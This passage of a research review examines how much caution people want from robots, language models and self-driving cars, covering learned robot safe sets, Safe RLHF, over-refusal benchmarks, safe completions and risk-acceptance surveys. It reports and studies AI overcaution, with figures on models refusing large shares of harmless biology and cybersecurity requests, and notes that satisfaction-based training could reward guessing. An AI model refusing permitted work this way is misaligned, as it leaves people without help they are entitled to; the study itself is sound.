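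Their method starts from the robot's safe set, the states from which it can still avoid a crash. For a state x, made up of the robot's position and heading, the function V(x) measures how close the robot would come to an obstacle if it steered away as well as it could under the worst disturbances. A positive value means the robot would miss the obstacle, and a negative value means it might not. The edge of the safe set is where V(x) = 0. A standard robot drives without restriction until it reaches that edge, then steers away as hard as it can.

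The supervisor can't calculate V(x) and relies instead on a rough idea of how well the robot steers. McPherson and colleagues represent this idea by another function, V_H, and assume that the supervisor steps in when V_H(x) falls to a safety margin μ. The intervention is unnecessary if V(x) is still positive and the robot has detected the obstacle.

To estimate a person's safe set, the researchers record the states x₁, …, x_p at which that person steps in. They also prepare a library of candidate functions, each based on a different assumption about how sharply the robot can turn. For each candidate V̂, they assume that the values at the intervention points vary around μ according to a normal distribution with variance σ². The values of μ and σ² that make the observed interventions most likely are

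$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{j=1}^{p}\hat V(x_j), \qquad \hat\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{j=1}^{p}\big(\hat V(x_j)-\hat\mu\big)^2.$$

With these estimates, the likelihood of the data under that candidate is

$$\big(2\pi e\,\hat\sigma^2\big)^{-p/2}.$$

The method picks the candidate belief about steering with the highest likelihood, which is the one with the smallest σ̂². Under that belief, the level of danger at which the person stepped in varied least.

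In the experiment, the simulated robots moved at 3 units and could turn at a rate of up to 1, so their tightest circle had a radius of 3. One participant's interventions best fitted a turning rate of 0.75, which gives a radius of 4. That person acted as if the robots needed a third more room to turn than they did.

The researchers recruited 12 people aged 18 to 29. Each steered a robot by keyboard for a minute to get used to how it moved. They then watched robots drive towards obstacles and chose when to step in, and these choices provided the data for the estimate. Finally, they supervised three teams of robots that travelled back and forth across a screen with ten obstacles.

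A robot detected and avoided an obstacle in 80% of encounters. In the other 20% it drove straight on, and the supervisor had to notice this from the robot's movement and remove the obstacle. Supervisors earned points for completed trips and lost points for crashes. They lost half as many points for removing an obstacle as for a crash, which discouraged them from stepping in whenever they were unsure. Each removal also made a new obstacle appear elsewhere, so they couldn't simply clear the screen.

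The three teams differed only in when they turned away from obstacles they had detected. The standard team used the true safe set, the learned team used the set estimated for its supervisor, and the cautious team behaved as if every obstacle were twice its real size. The analysis covers 11 participants because the researchers excluded anyone whose estimated safe set was less cautious than the standard one.

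| Safe set | Needless interventions per trial | Percentage of standard team's interventions | Percentage the model predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.54 | 100% | 100% |
| Learned | 7.31 | 58.3% | 55.4% |
| Cautious | 4.68 | 37.3% | 29% |

The learned and cautious sets both led to significantly fewer needless interventions than the standard set, and did not differ significantly from each other. The model's prediction was close for the learned team but too optimistic for the cautious team.

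The learned set could not have eliminated needless interventions, because its robots turned away at the average level of danger at which the supervisor had stepped in, and about half of the supervisor's interventions would come earlier than that. If the robots instead turned away at μ̂ + 2σ̂, they would avoid more than 97% of the states in which that person had stepped in, but they would take wider detours. A designer could therefore choose how much extra distance to accept in exchange for fewer needless interventions.

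The learned team took shorter detours than the cautious team for nine of the 11 participants. McPherson and colleagues expected people to prefer the learned team for that reason, but preference ratings did not differ significantly from neutral (p = 0.8). Participants also did not trust the learned team significantly more than the standard team (p = 0.21), and the researchers could not show conclusively that fewer needless interventions improved the team's performance.

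They suggest that people cared more about whether they could predict the robots than about short paths. When a robot makes an early, wide turn, its supervisor can see that it has detected the obstacle. If another robot from the same team keeps going straight, it probably needs help. The interventions recorded before the supervision task give this explanation some support, since the estimated safe sets of five participants implied gradual, early turns.

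The experiment did not test this explanation directly. Eleven people are too few to rule out a moderate preference, and an average near neutral could also result from opposite preferences that cancel out. Three participants also had estimated safe sets similar to the cautious set, so these participants were comparing two teams that behaved similarly.

For a robot on its own, turning as if obstacles were twice their real size is over-conservative, because it lengthens the path without preventing any crashes. But when a person is watching, that person makes nearly eight fewer needless interventions per trial if the robot turns this way. An engineer who measured only the robots' travel time would miss this benefit.

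### Robot arms that slow down near people

In a factory, a person may have to work within reach of a robot all day. In *Real-Time Adaptive Industrial Robots*, Hostettler, Mayer and colleagues (2024) asked 16 people from a university to build small Lego models beside a moving robot arm and hand them to it. In adaptive mode, the arm slowed down as the person came closer, in steps from 100% to 30% of its top speed for the task. It also steered around anyone closer than 40 centimetres. In non-adaptive mode, it moved at full speed along a fixed path. Everyone tried both modes, in random order.

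Fifteen of the 16 participants preferred the adaptive robot. They also reported a lower mental workload with it, at 8.36 compared with 9.65 on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire (p = 0.013). Three of the 15 said they would probably switch to the non-adaptive robot if they had a high output target.

The adaptive arm averaged 67.25% of full speed, which Hostettler and colleagues describe as a potential 33% loss of productivity. A movement of a given length therefore takes about 49% longer. But participants did not have to wait any longer, because the researchers had built in enough spare time for the arm to collect each finished model after 35 seconds in both modes. Participants got the comfort of a slower robot without its main drawback, and the three who mentioned output targets had to imagine the lost output.

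Speed may not have been the only reason for the preference. Three participants found the faster arm's noise stressful, and four disliked having to get out of its way. The researchers had also explained the adaptive behaviour beforehand. One participant felt safer knowing that the programmer had considered their safety, which suggests that the explanation itself may have improved some people's opinion of the robot.

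A larger and more recent experiment found less favourable reactions to robots that slow down. In *Safe, Fluent and Acceptable Motion Generation and Execution for Human–Robot Interaction* (Lopez, Aycard and colleagues, 2026), 111 people worked near a robot arm that avoided them by either slowing down or speeding up, leaving either a small or a large gap. None of the four combinations significantly changed participants' workload. However, people rated the arm as significantly more hesitant, fragile, weak and rough when it slowed down than when it sped up. On a four-point scale from confident to hesitant, its average rating was about 2.5 when it slowed down and 2.2 when it sped up. The size of the gap had little effect on these impressions.

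The two results are compatible, because a person can find a robot hesitant and still prefer to work beside it. Lopez and colleagues' ratings show that a slow, careful movement can look like uncertainty. They do not show which arm people would choose, because the study leaves perceived safety and trust to future work.

People also differ in how much room they want from a robot that drives past them. For *Learning Personalized Human-Aware Robot Navigation Using Virtual Reality Demonstrations* (de Heuvel, Corral and colleagues, 2022), 24 people drew a small robot's path on the floor of a virtual room and corridor. On average, the paths came no closer than about 1.1 metres. One participant wanted the robot to pass in a smooth curve within their field of view, while another wanted it to follow the wall. The researchers then trained a controller on each person's drawings. The controllers took longer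 routes and kept more distance than two standard planners, and participants found their routes significantly more comfortable.

That comparison probably overstates the advantage, because everyone saw the personalised controller last. Participants also strongly favoured personalised navigation even if it meant longer routes, but they were not waiting for the robot to bring them anything.

Workers can find larger machines uncomfortable for similar reasons. In *Perceived Safety of Workers in Encounters with Large Industrial AGVs* (2026), ten workers drew the paths they wanted large automated vehicles to take around them. Their discomfort came mainly from how closely a vehicle passed and when it started to turn away. They also felt slightly less safe in virtual reality than in the real encounters, so simulator experiments may overestimate how much caution people want. They could also underestimate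 this preference, since Haselberger and colleagues note that some drivers take more risks in a simulator because nobody can get hurt.

### People who choose a faster robot

Some people don't want a robot to be as careful as possible. In *Text2Interaction*, Thumm, Agia and colleagues (2024) let 18 people choose the speed of a robot arm that was going to hand them a screwdriver. The researchers demonstrated three settings, called beginner, intermediate and expert. The quarter-turn times in the table follow from the speed limits and exclude the time the arm needs to speed up and slow down.

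| Setting | Top joint speed (radians per second) | Time for a quarter turn (seconds) | Highest speed on contact with a person (metres per second) | People who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 0.25 | 6.3 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Intermediate | 0.4 | 3.9 | 0.15 | 9 |
| Expert | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 9 |

None of the 18 participants chose the slowest setting. If they had all picked at random, this would happen about once in 1,500 experiments, so they almost certainly considered it too slow. However, 16 of them had experience in robotics and may have been less nervous than most people. If they saw the names of the settings, some may also have avoided the one for beginners. Only a third reported a strong preference, so many may not have minded much which setting they used.

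Even in expert mode, a safety controller limited the arm's speed on contact to 0.2 metres per second, a slow walking pace at most. Participants could therefore have a much faster robot in exchange for a small increase in the force of a possible bump. A slow arm would also have made them wait for the screwdriver.

Slowness is even harder to ignore when a person and a robot carry something together, because neither can move ahead of the other. *Leveraging Passive Compliance of Soft Robotics for Physical Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025) reports that more than 60% of participants in such a task found the robot slower than they would have liked. Participants also felt less free to move as they wanted than pairs of people did in two earlier studies, averaging 2.53 on a five-point scale compared with 3.78 and 4.41.

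### Stakes, experience and waiting

These experiments suggest three reasons why one person welcomes a cautious robot and another finds it irritating. One is how risky the situation seems. Passengers in the driving simulator became less relaxed in rain and near oncoming trucks, even when the car drove exactly as before. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025) surveyed people about eight household tasks for a robot, some of which involved decisions that could affect a person's health. The riskier a task seemed, the more control people wanted to keep. Wanting control differs from wanting a cautious robot, though, since someone may want to make a decision personally and then have the robot carry it out quickly.

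Experience may also matter, but the evidence is mixed. The people who chose faster settings for the screwdriver robot mostly knew robotics, while those who preferred the slower arm beside the Lego task mostly did not. The robots and tasks also differed, so experience may not explain the contrast. Hostettler and colleagues also found that participants' pupils, which tend to widen with mental effort, became smaller over the session with both versions of the robot, possibly because people were getting used to it. *Integrating Perceptions* (2025), by contrast, found that people's sense of safety stayed about the same over repeated encounters with a robot. Neither experiment followed people through months of daily work, when their tolerance for a slow robot might change much more.

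Preferences also depend on who loses time. Safety rules can make a robot slower than the person beside it. *Socially interactive industrial robots* describes an assembly task in which the robot needed about 50 seconds for its part at the highest speed EU safety regulations allow. The worker finished in roughly half that time, then had to wait. The researchers expected the wait could cause boredom and frustration.

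However, a slow robot can be a relief when it sets the pace of the work. *Human factors and cognitive ergonomics in advanced industrial human-robot interaction*, an editorial, summarises an experiment by Van Dijk and colleagues that compared work led by a person with work led by a fast or slow robot. Changing the robot's pace could reduce time pressure and mental demands, and people with more autonomy reported lower workloads. The same speed could therefore suit a worker who is struggling to keep up but frustrate one who has already finished. A factory owner may also object to a slow robot if it reduces output.

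None of these experiments identifies a general level of caution beyond which most people would reject a robot or an automated car. To find one, researchers would have to test several levels, including some that most participants consider excessive, and make participants bear the resulting delay. In the driving experiments, passengers still liked the most cautious styles tested. The screwdriver experiment included a setting that everyone rejected, but its two faster settings differed fivefold in speed and half the participants chose each, so their ideal speed could lie within a wide range.

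A single threshold might not describe people well. *Integrating Perceptions* reports that participants' judgements of safety fell into distinct groups. McPherson and colleagues found similar differences among only 11 supervisors. Some stepped in almost as late as the true safe set allowed, while others wanted robots to treat obstacles as if they were twice as large.

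## Experiments on refusals by language models

A language model can avoid doing harm by refusing to answer, much as a robot can by parking in an empty corner. Refusing a harmless request is over-refusal, the language-model form of over-conservatism.

Models decline requests mainly because an answer may be harmful, for instance by helping someone build a weapon, or because it may be wrong when the model lacks the relevant information. A wrong answer usually misleads the person asking, but a harmful one may satisfy that person and hurt someone else.

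### Separate scores for helpfulness and harm

Companies commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies, a "reward model" learns to score replies by predicting which ones people prefer, and training then steers the chatbot towards replies with high scores. A single score is awkward when the more useful of two replies is also the more harmful.

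Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, instead treated helpfulness as reward and harm as cost. Crowdworkers first labelled each reply safe or unsafe, and could call it safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They then ranked replies to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The researchers used the helpfulness rankings to train a reward model R, which predicts that people will find reply y₁ more helpful than y₂ with probability

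$$\sigma\big(R(y_1) - R(y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A cost model C learned from the harm rankings in the same way. It also learned from the safety labels, which fix its zero point, because it predicts that a crowdworker will label reply y unsafe with probability σ(C(y)). A cost of 0 therefore means an even chance of an "unsafe" label, while a cost of −3 means a chance of about 5%. Finally, a Lagrangian method trained the chatbot to solve

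$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[R(y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(y)] \le d.$$

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) also uses this notation for the limit. Dai and colleagues instead add a constant to the cost, so a larger constant means a stricter limit.

People set the level of caution at two points in this procedure. The instructions to crowdworkers determine which replies count as unsafe, and the researchers then choose d. Dai and colleagues wanted every reply to have a cost of at most zero, but this is hard to enforce, so they limited the average cost instead. Unlike the costs in robot benchmarks, these costs can be negative, so very safe replies can offset a harmful one in the average. For example, nine replies with a cost of −2 and one with a cost of 10 have an average cost of −0.8, which meets a limit of zero.

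A tight limit leads to over-refusal even if the cost model is accurate. Suppose that every request is harmless, that each answer has a reward of 10 and a cost of −1, and that each refusal has a reward of 0 and a cost of −5. If the limit on average cost is 0, the chatbot can answer everything. If the limit is −3, it must refuse half of the requests, although none of its answers is unsafe.

A crude cost model can also make a chatbot refuse harmless questions, even when the cost limit is sensible. If the model associates the word "attack" with violence, it may give a high cost to answers about heart attacks, and training will then push the chatbot to refuse questions about them. In *Safe RLHF*, the final cost model matched the crowdworkers' safety labels about 86% of the time. The crowdworkers' agreement rate on safety was only 67%, so part of the error may come from disagreement about what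 is harmful.

Dai and colleagues used the method to train Alpaca-7B, a small open model, in three rounds. The share of harmful replies to their test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human evaluators also found the final model more helpful, by a margin that corresponds to winning about 89% of comparisons on the usual Elo scale. Many of the test prompts covered dangerous topics or came from attempts to provoke the model, so these results are weak evidence of how often it refused harmless requests.

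They also tried seven fixed penalties on cost. Penalties of 5 or more, or of 0.5 or less, improved one aim but worsened the other. Even the moderate penalties did worse than a multiplier that changed during training.

Later methods change how strictly or when the limit applies. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF does not guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and proposes constraints that hold with high confidence. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model writes each reply. In principle, a company could then set different limits on the same model for a children's app and a research laboratory.

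### Measuring over-refusal

A refusal rate means little unless one knows what the model refused. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, therefore measure two rates:

$$\text{over-refusal} = P(\text{refusal} \mid \text{harmless prompt}), \qquad \text{harmful compliance} = P(\text{unsafe reply} \mid \text{harmful prompt}).$$

The researchers tested 21 models that anyone can download and used other language models to classify the replies. The table gives results for five of the models on OR-Bench, a benchmark known for harmless requests that look dangerous.

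| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |

Qwen-2.5-7B refused fewer harmless requests than Llama-3-8B and gave unsafe replies to fewer harmful ones, so Llama's extra refusals did not make it safer than Qwen. Airavata-7B refused two-fifths of the harmless requests and still gave unsafe replies to more than a tenth of the harmful ones.

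Across all 21 models, the two rates had almost no correlation (−0.03). A trade-off could still exist, because the models differ in how far they fall short of the best attainable combination of the two rates, and these differences can hide what would happen if a developer made any one model stricter. Most of the models are also small and older than today's leading models.

Over-refusal rates depend heavily on the prompts. Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of harmless prompts on the OR-Bench benchmark, 4.22% on XSTest, and 2.80% on BOLD, a set of ordinary prompts about different groups of people. Models also refused harmless prompts about some groups more often than prompts about others. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.32% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people, and Llama-3-8B declined to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish. The harmful-compliance figures are less reliable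 because the two judge models often disagreed about which replies were harmful.

Some newer commercial models refuse far more often in specialised fields. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested several models on biology research prompts, running each prompt five times. On the 12 harmless prompts, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7%. Their overall refusal rates imply that both models refused all 120 attempts at the remaining prompts, so Opus 4.7's additional refusals were all on harmless prompts. Mistral Large 3 refused only one of all 180 attempts. These results come from a small set of prompts in one field, so they don't describe the models' behaviour in general.

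Recent models still answer many harmful requests. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 harmful prompts to 16 models, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models complied fully 17% of the time and partly another 4%. The experiment had no harmless prompts for comparison, so a model that refused everything would have received a perfect score.

Developers' own reports show that safer handling of harmful requests sometimes, but not always, comes with more over-refusal. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that, in cybersecurity tests of its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more. In July, it reported that Claude Opus 5 combined a high rate of harmless replies to harmful requests with one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

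Some refusals come from separate programs rather than from the model itself. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has classifiers that, like the shields on a robot, stop the main model from answering certain requests. Anthropic reported very low over-refusal for Fable 5 on prompts about its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. However, *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing company Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, evaluators found that it refused about 35% of the tasks.

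When a classifier blocks Fable 5, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, so a false alarm disrupts the user less than an outright refusal would. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes an Anthropic statement that more than 95% of sessions involve no such switch. Most people rarely ask about biology or cybersecurity, so the system can be almost unusable for one profession even when switches are rare on average. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wide safety margin for cybersecurity and said that its classifiers would continue to block some harmless uses.

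### From refusing to answering within limits

Models trained to refuse often have to guess what the user intends. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) report in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a technical question about igniting a pyrotechnic material, but refused a reworded version that sounded more malicious, although both asked for the same information. Judging a request by its wording can thus make a model both too lax and too cautious on the same subject.

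For GPT-5, OpenAI replaced this approach with "safe completions", which judge the reply instead of the request. During reinforcement learning, each reply to a safety-related prompt gets a score of

$$r = h \times s,$$

where h is its helpfulness and s its safety, both from 0 to 1. A reply can be helpful by doing what the user asked, or by explaining why the model can't do it and offering a useful alternative.

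Suppose a detailed answer to a risky question has a helpfulness of 0.9 but a safety of 0.3, so it scores 0.27. A general answer without the dangerous details might have a helpfulness of 0.6 and a safety of 1, for a score of 0.6. A bare refusal is just as safe but has a helpfulness of 0.1, so it scores 0.1. The model therefore learns to give the general answer. Unlike in Safe RLHF, very safe replies cannot make up for a harmful one, because each reply has its own score. However, the risky answer here still scores higher than the bare refusal, so the method relies on accurate safety scores and on the model finding a good alternative.

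OpenAI also changed which replies it allows. Under its earlier policy, models were to refuse anything that resembled advice on wrongdoing. The new policy forbids replies that would make a harmful act materially easier, so a model may describe car thieves' common methods in broad terms. This change should eliminate some refusals.

Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion version gave safer replies to ambiguous requests and was about as safe on harmless and malicious ones. Its helpfulness score was slightly higher on harmless requests and more than one point higher, on a four-point scale, on malicious ones. The higher score on malicious requests is weak evidence about over-refusal, because the scale gives a bare refusal 1 point and a refusal with useful safety information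 or alternatives 2 or 3. A model can therefore score higher while still refusing.

GPT-5 showed a clearer improvement over o3. The share of safe replies rose by 9 percentage points on ambiguous requests and 10 on malicious ones, and helpfulness rose for every kind of request. The two models also differed in many other ways, so the new safety training may not account for all of the improvement.

Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, judged replies to 2,000 prompts related to illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of GPT-5's replies safe, compared with 85% of o3's. They found GPT-5's reply more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3's in 32%. In the controlled comparison, the safe-completion version led 90% to 87% on safety and 53% to 30% on helpfulness. OpenAI was testing its own method, but the reviewers did not know which model had written each reply.

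GPT-5's remaining failures were also less serious than o3's. Automated graders put 14.7% of its unsafe replies to prompts about biological risks in the two most harmful categories, compared with 42.7% of o3's. *ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a more cautious approach, keeping the boundary at which a model refuses but adding explanations and constructive alternatives.

### How people react to different refusals

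In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether people prefer such replies. They collected 3,840 sets of ratings from 480 people in the United States. Participants saw neutral questions, each with a motive to imagine having. For a question about how vaccines work, they imagined being either a medical student or someone writing a speech to claim falsely that vaccines are harmful.

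They then received one of five replies: a direct refusal with no reason, an explained refusal, a redirection that declined the request but offered related information, a partial answer that gave general information without specifics, or a full answer. The table shows the estimated average ratings on seven-point scales.

| Reply | Satisfaction | Ethically appropriate | Would use again | Frustration |
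|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.52 | 5.96 | 5.49 | 2.30 |
| Partial answer | 4.11 | 5.34 | 4.28 | 3.41 |
| Explained refusal | 2.84 | 4.51 | 3.30 | 4.61 |
| Redirection | 2.78 | 4.25 | 3.24 | 4.57 |
| Direct refusal | 2.07 | 3.60 | 2.51 | 5.15 |

A direct refusal lowered satisfaction by 3.45 points compared with a full answer. The drop was 2.68 points with an explained refusal, 2.74 with redirection, and only 1.41 with a partial answer. People seem to have cared much more about getting some of the information than about being told why it was withheld.

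The imagined motive made little difference overall. The type of reply accounted for about 22% of the variation in ratings of ethical appropriateness, and the motive for 0.04%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that people with malicious motives reacted more negatively to refusals than people with harmless ones. Their regression can't support this, because its terms for motive, reply and experimental group overlap completely under the experiment's design.

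Adding the terms together gives meaningful estimates, which are in the opposite direction for direct refusals. Compared with a full answer to a harmless request, a direct refusal lowered satisfaction by 3.94 points when the motive was harmless and by 3.28 when it was malicious. For partial answers, the losses were almost the same, at 1.56 and 1.58 points. A partial answer therefore suits a system that can't tell what a user intends.

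Participants preferred full answers even when imagining a malicious motive. However, the questions were ordinary and the researchers had screened every reply for harmful content, so nobody saw, for example, working instructions for a weapon. The researchers also could not check whether people stayed in their assigned roles, and someone pretending to plan a fraud may judge a reply differently from a real fraudster.

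A user who doesn't notice that a partial answer leaves something out may take it as complete, and these ratings may not reflect that drawback. Zheng and colleagues made the partial answers deliberately vague, with no statement that anything was missing, yet participants rated them slightly more transparent than explained refusals (4.41 compared with 4.25). In OpenAI's published example, by contrast, GPT-5 openly declines to give the dangerous details and then offers alternatives.

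How a model explains a refusal may also affect how users respond. Li and colleagues found that most of the models they tested usually justified refusals on ethical grounds, which puts the blame on the user. They warn that this may make people feel ashamed or provoked, but they analysed the models' replies and did not measure users' reactions.

### When the model says it can't answer

A model that refuses whenever it is unsure can make fewer false statements but may also withhold correct ones. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which a large Llama 3.1 model had the lowest error rate on the questions it attempted, but wrongly refused 56.77% of the answerable questions.

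One experiment measured how people respond when a system refuses to answer. In it, 599 people in the United States each read 18 replies to general questions, such as whether spicy food causes ulcers. The system refused to answer zero, two or four of the questions, depending on the group. Half of the remaining replies were correct and half were plausible but false. When the system refused, some groups read only that it could not answer. Others also read that it had found too little relevant information or conflicting information.

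Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5.

| Refusals among 18 replies | Explanation | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.78 | 2.97 | – |
| Two | No | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 |
| Two | Yes | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 |
| Four | No | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 |
| Four | Yes | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 |

When refusals were infrequent (11%), explaining them raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. When they were frequent (22%), the increase from 1.24 to 1.41 was not statistically significant. Without explanations, frequency made no significant difference, perhaps because ratings were already close to the lowest possible score. The experiment didn't test higher rates, so it can't show how people would react to a system that refuses half of their questions.

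In every group that saw refusals, participants preferred wrong answers to refusals. They rated the accuracy of wrong answers at about 3.1 out of 5, compared with 3.9 for correct ones, so they apparently valued getting an answer even when they had some doubt about it.

Participants rated the system's other answers as equally accurate whether or not it sometimes refused. Refusals also did not significantly lower their overall opinion of the system, except among people with a strong dislike of uncertainty. These people rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher than the systems that sometimes did.

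The participants had not chosen the questions and did not have to act on the answers. Someone deciding whether to combine two medicines has much more to lose from a false answer, and might welcome a refusal that would irritate them in a quiz.

### Why satisfaction cannot set the limit

If Nahar and colleagues' system maximised only satisfaction, it would never refuse. Even an answer certain to be wrong would score about 2.99, compared with 1.91 for the best-received refusals. The researchers warn that RLHF could therefore reward guessing.

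Counting the harm from wrong answers separately from satisfaction can make refusing the better choice. If the system has a 50% chance of being right, answering would have an expected satisfaction of 3.38 in the group with two explained refusals, which is 1.47 more than refusing. Since the answer is wrong half the time, refusing is better only if each wrong answer does harm worth more than 2.94 satisfaction points. With a 10% chance of error, the harm would have to be worth about 18 points. That may be reasonable for a question about medicines and far too high for one about chewing gum, but satisfaction ratings can't show how large the harm is, because a user who believes a false answer doesn't know it is wrong.

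People's ratings also depend on what researchers ask them. OpenAI told its reviewers to consider which reply best balanced being helpful with avoiding harm, and they still favoured safe completions. Such ratings are a better guide than satisfaction alone, but reviewers can only account for harm they recognise. They may not know, for instance, which details of a laboratory procedure are dangerous.

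Current training does not always follow users' wishes either. Zheng and colleagues tested six systems that score replies, including reward models of the kind used in RLHF. The systems often ranked partial answers last, although users preferred partial answers to every kind of refusal. Training on users' ratings could correct this, but it would also favour full answers to people with harmful aims. One imagined motive in the experiment was to recover deleted messages from someone else's phone. The ratings did not include the view of the phone's owner, who would have the strongest reason to want a refusal.

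## Surveys of acceptable risk and the question of who sets the limit

One can choose a cost limit by asking people how much risk they would accept, or by inferring it from the risks they already take, as Chauncey Starr tried to do in 1969. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein explain in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* that Starr assumed society had already found, by trial and error, a nearly ideal balance between each activity's risks and benefits. From data on several industries and activities, he concluded that acceptable risk rises with roughly the cube of the benefit, so people would accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit. He also concluded that people accept about 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary hazards that provide the same benefit, such as food preservatives.

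Starr's assumption is doubtful, because people may put up with a risk that they don't know about or can't avoid. Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *How safe is safe enough?*, therefore asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge 30 activities and technologies. The participants generally considered current risks too high, but they accepted more risk from activities they saw as more beneficial, as Starr had found. Later questionnaires suggested that the amount of risk people accept depends on control, familiarity and the potential for catastrophe, as well as on whether they choose the risk.

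Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the exercise with 83 Americans recruited online. Anyone who called an activity too risky completed the sentence "To be acceptable, it would have to be ____ times safer". On average, participants who had first rated the risks of all 30 activities wanted motor vehicles to be 7.9 times safer, while those who had first rated the benefits wanted them to be 4.7 times safer. Thinking about the benefits of cars may therefore make people less demanding about their safety. However, the same participants wanted skiing to be 7 to 12 times safer and handguns hardly safer at all, and these odd results cast doubt on the figures for single activities.

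These answers were about ordinary cars with human drivers. People may therefore want an automated car to be several times safer than today's traffic partly because they are dissatisfied with how safe that traffic is.

### How much safer than a human driver?

*How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019) surveyed 499 people in China. About half judged the risks of human-driven cars, and the rest judged those of self-driving cars. Each person rated a series of risks, such as one road death a year among 10,000 people, from "never accept" to "fully accept". The researchers compared the death rates that equal shares of the two groups accepted, rather than asking people how many times safer self-driving cars should be. They found that self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones.

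Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, found similar results with 549 people in South Korea. The average multiple for deaths was 5.5 in Korea and 4.7 in China, and for crashes that only damaged property it was 3.5 in both countries. The next table compares the actual death rates with the rates that half of each group would accept.

| Road deaths per million people per year | South Korea | China |
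|---|---|---|
| Actual rate | 85 | 188 |
| Acceptable to half, human drivers | 10 | 2.1 |
| Acceptable to half, self-driving cars | 2.2 | 0.5 |

By this measure, self-driving cars would have to be 38 times safer than current traffic in Korea and 376 times safer in China. But half of the Chinese participants would accept human driving only if it were about 90 times safer than it is, and people in China travel by road anyway, so answering "hard to accept" evidently doesn't mean that someone would stay at home. The multiple of four to five is more informative because both groups answered the same question, so any general tendency to demand too much largely cancels out.

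As a check, the researchers told 120 young Koreans about a self-driving taxi five times as safe as the average driver. These participants accepted its risks about as readily as another group accepted those of an ordinary taxi (4.61 and 4.62 on a ten-point scale), but they felt more fear.

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, asked Americans directly for a threshold. In the first of three experiments, 1,745 people used a slider to show how much safer than the average human driver a ride-sharing service's car or driver would have to be before they would ride with it. The slider ran from 0% (the average accident rate) to 100% (no accidents). Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. On this scale, a car that avoids a share x of accidents is 1/(1 − x) times as safe, so Liu and colleagues' multiple of four to five corresponds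 to avoiding 75% to 80% of accidents.

In the other two experiments, participants said what percentage of drivers the car would have to outperform. In the third, with 1,925 people, the average answer was 79% for a self-driving car and 68% for a human driver. Converting these percentages into a multiple requires knowing how accident rates vary between drivers. The question in the second experiment was also confusing, because its examples described percentage reductions in the risk of death but its answer scale was for a rank.

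More recent surveys measure willingness to ride without specifying how safe the car is. eDriving's *13% of US drivers would trust riding in self-driving vehicles* (2025) reports that 53% of drivers in a survey by the motoring organisation AAA would not choose to ride in a robotaxi. In *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025*, Zhang and Steinbach found that comfort with robotaxis fell over those years, while comfort with fully automated trains rose.

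Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. For the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026), 84 people in a city, a town and a rural area discussed this standard with experts in workshops. The share who found it reasonable rose from 38% beforehand to 73% afterwards. Most rejected the average driver as a standard and accepted the legal one only once they understood that it was higher. The sample was not representative, and participants did not have to say how many times safer than human drivers the vehicles should be. They mostly described good driving as behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, and few knew the accident statistics.

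### Why stated demands may be too high

Most people think they drive better than average. In Shariff and colleagues' first experiment, the typical respondent believed there would be 66% fewer accidents if everyone drove as they did. Someone who really was that safe would increase their risk by switching to a car only 10% safer than average. People who rated their own driving as safer also demanded a safer car.

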